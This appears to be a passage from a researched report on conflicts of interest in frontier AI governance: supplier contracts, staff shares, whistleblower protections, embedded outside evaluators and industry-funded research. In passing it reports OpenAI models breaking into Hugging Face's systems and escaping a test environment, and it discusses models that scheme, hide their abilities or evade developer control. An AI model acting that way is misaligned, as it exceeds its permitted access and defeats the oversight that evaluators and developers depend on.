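Suppliers' contracts can give them influence beyond that of their shares. In April Google promised Anthropic $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if the company reached certain milestones. Rijo found in the contracts published with Anthropic's share sale that Google can tie the later payments to revenue targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the company received and installed AMD chips. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes grow at 9% a year, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement. After five years without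 payment, $1 billion of notes would become about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

If a $5 billion payment from Google depended on Anthropic reaching a revenue target by the end of December, and the people testing a new model asked in November for six more weeks, Google would not have to intervene. Anthropic's own finance staff would point out what the delay could cost, and the testers would know this before they asked. A contract condition like this takes effect without a vote, whereas a shareholder with 13% of the votes can be outvoted. The payment works like the bonus in the two-task model, except that it goes to a whole company.

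The example is invented because Anthropic blacked out the real revenue targets. American rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. Those targets are among the most useful numbers in the contracts for judging Anthropic's independence, because they influence nobody if the company will pass them easily.

Money that depends on Anthropic meeting targets has also become less important. Google bought $10 billion of shares in November, replacing half of the $20 billion it had still to provide, and AMD's purchase used up half of its commitment, so Anthropic has that cash unconditionally. According to Zinner, the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. Mowshowitz had put the money it already held at $131 billion.

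Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic can draw on savings for a few years, but it has bought computing power on the assumption that sales will keep growing fast. A long pause would therefore cost the company far more now than when it first promised to pause if necessary, whatever its executives believe about safety.

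None of this proves that a supplier has pressured Anthropic, and Zinner makes the same reservation about the suppliers' rights. Suppliers also have reasons to show restraint, since one that owns shares would damage its own investment by cutting Anthropic off, and Anthropic buys from several competing firms.

Microsoft's history with OpenAI comes closer to showing a supplier using its influence. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, which uses data from 2023 and early 2024, calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite". Part of Microsoft's investment was credit for its own cloud computing service, so OpenAI spent that part on Microsoft's services while Microsoft kept its financial interest in OpenAI. Microsoft also had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did. Common Wealth also says that Microsoft, which had no seat on OpenAI's board, pushed OpenAI to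 pause work on more advanced models and make a product from the one it had, which became ChatGPT. If so, Microsoft's pressure helped start the commercial race in AI.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft never did so, but after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was enough to get him reinstated.

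OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. When OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business, and OpenAI has since bought from Cerebras and others. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Because Microsoft cannot appoint a director, the amount OpenAI owes it for these services is probably a better guide to its influence than its shareholding.

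### Staff as shareholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shares give employees a reason to support reckless profit-seeking, which they might otherwise oppose because they lose their jobs if the company fails. Startups have little cash and need scarce engineers, so they pay them partly in equity. Suppose a cautious plan would leave an engineer's shares worth $1 million, while a risky one has an even chance of making them worth $3 million or nothing. The risky plan is worth $1.5 million to her on average, while a colleague with only a salary gains nothing from it. If the plan fails, the engineer can find another job within weeks.

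The chapter calls such employees, and suppliers with equity, "superstakeholders". Its main example is the staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023, though it acknowledges that its account of the staff's motives is speculative.

One remedy in the chapter is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if it does not. The chapter describes two difficulties. Whoever measures safety would have great power over everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. The worst damage might also appear long after the three years ended. The teachers' case suggests a third difficulty. If pay depended on the number of reported incidents, staff could most easily improve the figure by reporting fewer incidents.

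Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares, and the votes these carry, if they join a rival, according to Rijo. The company's public listing may still make them more independent by letting them sell shares. An engineer whose wealth consists of shares she cannot sell has a strong reason to keep quiet until she can, but once she has sold some, she can afford to object or resign.

### Resignations and dismissals

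Some staff have acted against their financial interest. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). People who resign usually forfeit unvested shares, which makes their warnings more credible than those of executives who stay, though the warnings may still be wrong.

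Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

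This counts against the simplest version of the superstakeholder argument, in which owning shares determines what people think. It counts less against the version about what they do, because Axios describes fear and debate, not a mass threat to leave like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made such a threat less likely. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details.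 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person but never in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model.

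Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts while OpenAI withholds the details. It may have good reasons, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can sincerely enforce its confidentiality rules and still catch mainly the people whose work involves talking to outsiders. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut METR's access, but in November OpenAI announced that METR would be one of its embedded evaluators. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. That could happen whatever OpenAI's motives, because an employee who sees a guard escort a safety researcher from the building, and hears no specific reason, may become more careful about what they say.

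On the day the letter appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Employees who leave deprive a company of skill it can hardly replace and send the public a signal. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics and may get worse. If every worried employee left Anthropic, only those who were not worried would remain to cast the staff vote that can decide a seat on its board. Bengio's advice is therefore better for someone whose objections management ignores than for someone who can still stop a launch. Bengio also has an interest of his own, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that could hire some of those who leave, though this interest is small compared with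 that of an executive who has billions at stake.

### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Several laws forbid dismissing someone for reporting a crime or a breach of regulations. Employees who warn about a danger that is still legal are less protected, and many decisions about AI models could create dangers of this kind.

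California narrowed the gap in whistleblower protection with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They may also report breaches of the statute. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

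If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding test would force the company to produce its reasons. An engineer outside the safety team, however, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

Since Anthropic's listing, federal securities law has barred it from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, whether to a manager or to the government. OpenAI is still private, but the law also protects its staff if they report a suspected securities violation to the SEC. An employee who knows that a company has lied to investors about its safety tests may therefore have more legal protection than one who knows only that the tests are too short.

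Contracts can deter people from speaking out even when the law would protect them. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For some employees these shares were most of their wealth, so the risk of losing them would have been enough to keep most of them quiet. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

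Under California's Senate Bill 53, whether an employee is protected depends on whom they tell as well as what they say. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR.

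## Safety evaluators and oversight boards that depend on the companies they check

An outside evaluator gets most of its information about unreleased AI models from the company that builds them. The company decides whether to give the evaluator access, what to show it and, often, what it may publish. Private checkers in other industries have depended on the companies they check in similar ways for decades, and economists have measured the effects of this dependence on pollution audits in India and bond ratings in the United States.

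### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and send the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a breach risked losing the next year's work.

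The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, they picked each plant's auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the technicians found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants typically differ) on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

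Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's problem was not that it attracted unusually dishonest people.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or repeat measurements. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, and accurate reports might have changed much less if no one had been able to act on them.

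### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies once sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses that gap to compare the two agencies.

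One study compared bonds that both Moody's and S&P had rated. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P started charging borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds where S&P had the most reason to please the borrower, because it could expect larger fees or because the borrower's credit was weaker.

This was not an experiment, and S&P's new ratings could have been more accurate than its old ones, but a general improvement in accuracy would probably not have favoured the customers who paid most. The result could also have come about without anyone at S&P acting dishonestly. Rating a bond takes judgement, and settling small doubts in the customer's favour would be enough to produce the same pattern.

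### What AI evaluators depend on

Several of the best-known AI evaluators avoid the most obvious kind of dependence by refusing fees from the companies they review. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, relies on donations. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR also accepts access to models and free tokens from the companies it assesses. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and companies bill customers by the token.

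Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with a flat no. One reason given is that METR's free tokens are worth cash, since tokens are the main thing AI developers sell. That is true, but METR has $71 million in pledges and could buy a lot of tokens for public models. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Losing access to Anthropic's models would probably affect METR much more than paying for its tokens.

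The prospect of future work can have a similar effect. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December 2026. The two intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early in 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings about OpenAI while negotiating with the company for better access.

People also move between AI companies and the bodies that check them, or know each other well. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit. American law also bars a firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within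 the past year. This rule now protects Anthropic's accounts but not its safety reports.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly ended its link to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

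METR also has ties to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, founded the centre that METR came from. None of these ties amounts to a bribe, and some exist because the field had only a few hundred people for most of its history. But a METR employee who wrote a damning report might be writing about friends, and might upset people close to a past funder. Under Thompson's definition, those are conflicts of interest regardless of what the employee writes.

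### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in development, so testing the final version could not have prevented the break-in. Risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by questioning a chatbot. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hopes to work as an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

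In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators embedded in the company, whom he compared to the supervisors that governments place in banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the six METR staff have company hardware, workspace and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

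The comparison with banks makes outside evaluators look more independent than they are. A bank supervisor works for the state and has a legal right to inspect the bank's records. Anthropic can end an evaluator's review, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Gyges is right about this and about the difference in size between METR, which has about 35 employees, and Anthropic, which has thousands.

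Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still gain from good news about Claude, because in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services built on it.

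Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. As NPR noted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears to give much more restricted access than Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models deceive or manipulate people. They may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request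 for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that exist only inside the company. The second restriction is more serious. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was prone to breaking out of its test environment, as happened in July, it would tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but could not tell the public. The committee receives the full, unredacted findings and can stop a release, so the effect of unpublished findings depends on whether it is willing to use that power.

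Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

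Another condition bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This is reasonable in that employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work. But it lets OpenAI limit what Apollo can publish from its most candid source, at a time when staff know that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

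Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience is useful, but it may make it harder for Apollo to find that the methods failed.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns to repeat what earns it a reward. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but its consulting role and OpenAI's reported interest in buying it make it a weak candidate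 for an independent check.

OpenAI can ask all four to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks makes sense when a report describes a security hole that the company has not yet fixed. A delay of several months could have nearly the same effect as a veto, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most revealing report that this kind of access has produced so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because if each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

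METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of that time came before Anthropic announced the closer access of October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

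METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

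METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though it was much less sure of this estimate. If that is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI supplied the other 0.8. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Model development may not speed up by as much, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

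Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

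Anthropic has a credible reason for the redactions, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals, and publishing it could also make the race more dangerous. But the same redactions serve both the company's commercial interest and public safety, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to any particular redaction. Earlier in the year, by contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

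METR criticised Anthropic directly in a second document. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

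The numbers barely differ, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was sure it had not reached a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may not have caused the announcement, but it had made it more awkward for Anthropic to say nothing.

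A similar disagreement had occurred in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the same part of an earlier Anthropic report and found that its evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. Anthropic then gave METR more access, although it could have chosen a more lenient evaluator.

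Gyges's "no" is too strong. METR gets free tokens from the company it evaluates, has friends there and has no right to access, yet it has twice said publicly that the company's reasoning was faulty. But it has not yet faced the hardest case, in which it concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use. Both times, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and neither review obstructed a sale. A finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed may even have pleased investors, who were about to buy its shares. METR's independence will be much easier to judge if it ever faces that harder case.

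The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to check evaluators without revealing secrets. Technicians there repeated the auditors' measurements, and the auditors knew this might happen. Similarly, a second team from another evaluator or a government could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions as METR.

### Google's council and Meta's board

Companies have also created bodies to judge their own work. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to advise it on AI ethics. Google picked the eight members and planned four meetings that year. The council could only make recommendations, and it had no money of its own.

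More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the company's AI advisory council, Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The ease with which Google closed the council shows that it depended on the company, whether or not James belonged on it.

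Facebook, now Meta, did more to protect the independence of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that the company has removed or left up. The board started taking cases in October 2020. Facebook funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. It initially put in $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs and then selected other members with them. Later the board took the lead in selecting its own members. The trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not for how they vote.

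Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol, but told Facebook that it could not leave the penalty indefinite, and Facebook set it at two years. Google's council never had comparable power to make a binding decision in a case of great political importance.

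The board has had less power to obtain information and to influence decisions that affect the whole business. In the Trump case it sent Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven, including some about how its design choices had spread Trump's posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It could still rule on individual posts under the new rules, but it could not stop Meta from changing the rules.

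An irrevocable trust, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, would suit AI evaluators well. If Anthropic and OpenAI each paid several years' costs into one, an evaluator could keep paying its staff after a harsh report. However, the companies could still cut off its access to their models. Meta's board depends less on access because most of the posts it judges are public.

### Choosing and paying auditors differently

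The simplest proposal is to copy the Gujarat system, with a regulator charging each large developer a levy and assigning evaluators from a list. The US Senate voted for a similar arrangement in 2010, after inflated credit ratings had helped cause the financial crisis. An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have created a board to assign agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law required a study instead, and issuers continued to choose their agencies. Issuers and the large agencies had good reasons to prefer the old system, and the proposal did not fail because of any obvious technical flaw.

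Auditors could themselves be licensed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued for accrediting AI auditors and giving them protected access to companies' systems. Accountancy has a similar system. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies, that inspects those companies' auditors and can punish them. Licensing can remove incompetent or dishonest auditors, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors, so even honest ones have an interest in being hired again.

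Disclosure takes fewer resources than other safeguards, and some of it is already happening. METR says it will report any conflicts it cannot remove. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. This information can help readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't give them a second opinion when only one team has had access.

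The usual objection to stricter rules is that almost nobody would qualify. Most people who can tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities have worked at an AI company, studied with people who do, or taken money from the same few donors. Excluding all of them would leave the work to people who could easily be fooled.

This is a serious objection to banning ties but a weaker one to random assignment, which needs only some teams without close ties to the company under review. If five teams are competent and two are too close to Anthropic, a regulator can draw from the other three to evaluate Anthropic and send those two to Google. With so few teams, though, each will evaluate the same companies repeatedly and may become too close to them. Steady public funding would help over time, because it could pay to train people who never had to work for a developer first.

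The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a different objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing". No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. In Gujarat, a technician could check a reading by putting a second instrument in the chimney, but two able AI evaluators could study the same model and honestly disagree, as METR's own team did about how fast Anthropic was moving. Until there is a right answer to compare with, nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy. Her argument also implies that redactions do more harm, since researchers can't develop better methods from evidence they never see.

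More evaluators would also mean more places from which secrets could leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers will cite such incidents when they refuse evaluators access, sometimes with good reason.

### What the law requires

The first American state laws on advanced AI relied mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required yearly independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also centres on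 published frameworks and incident reports.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, meaning they had not committed to having their own staff check whether they followed the policy. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its framework, but vague commitments are harder to breach, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a breach.

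The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception gives a company that wants to avoid external evaluation little reason to help end the shortage of evaluators.

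Some laws do require independent audits for narrower purposes. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

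The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on independence. The largest online platforms and search engines must have an outside audit every year. The auditor may not sell the company related services in the twelve months before or after the audit, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and must be replaced after ten years. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

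## Company money in research, lobbying and elections

A regulator can assign evaluators to AI companies only if a law allows it, and the evaluators need research to know what to look for. AI companies influence both by lobbying lawmakers and funding some of the research. In 2026 the companies, their executives and their investors also funded campaigns for and against politicians who had proposed such laws.

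### Who pays the researchers

Governments often ask academics for independent advice on AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined how independent those academics were, using public information on 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. Forty-nine had published on the ethics of AI, and the researchers could trace the funding of 33 of them. Of those 33, 19 had won grants or awards from a large technology company, and 32 had at some time received a grant, studentship or job from one.

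The other 16 had published too little about their funding to classify, so between 65% and 98% of the ethics researchers had at least one such tie. An old internship counts the same as a current grant in these figures, which cover only four elite universities and don't show whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without.

A newer study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025), covers far more papers. It draws on the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This gap may exist because companies fund better work, or because their computing power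 makes more striking results possible. The data end at about the time ChatGPT was released, and they miss any funding that authors did not acknowledge.

Research on social media suggests that missing acknowledgements could matter a great deal. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Google, Meta, Microsoft or X. It found such ties behind 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered.

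About a third of the 80 academic editors, who decide what gets published, also had ties, and no published paper disclosed them. The researchers could also check CVs for editors, and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them, so the true figures for authors may be higher. However, the definition of a tie is broad and includes writing one paper with a Google employee, even if no money changed hands.

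Nobody appears to have done the same check across AI research. In one subfield, language technology for education, *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) found 20 papers that acknowledged industry support, and few papers that discussed any conflict of interest arising from their funding.

### Measuring what the money does

Medical researchers have gone beyond counting financial ties. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and that trials of similar drugs are often similar enough to compare. Researchers can therefore study sponsorship much as they would study a drug, by sorting the trials into two groups according to who paid and comparing the results.

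Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. The bias probably enters through choices those checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would raise the ratio without any bias.

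Full control by the sponsor may make results that favour the sponsor more likely. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of trials with mixed funding.

AI research has no evidence comparable to the drug review, which could draw on thousands of trials. AI researchers seldom study the same question in the same way, may not declare their funding, and disagree about what counts as a bad result for an AI model. METR found that Anthropic had understated the speed-up in its own research, which is one useful comparison between a company's account and an outsider's. AI researchers could start building similar evidence by having companies and outsiders run the same safety test on the same model and publish both results.

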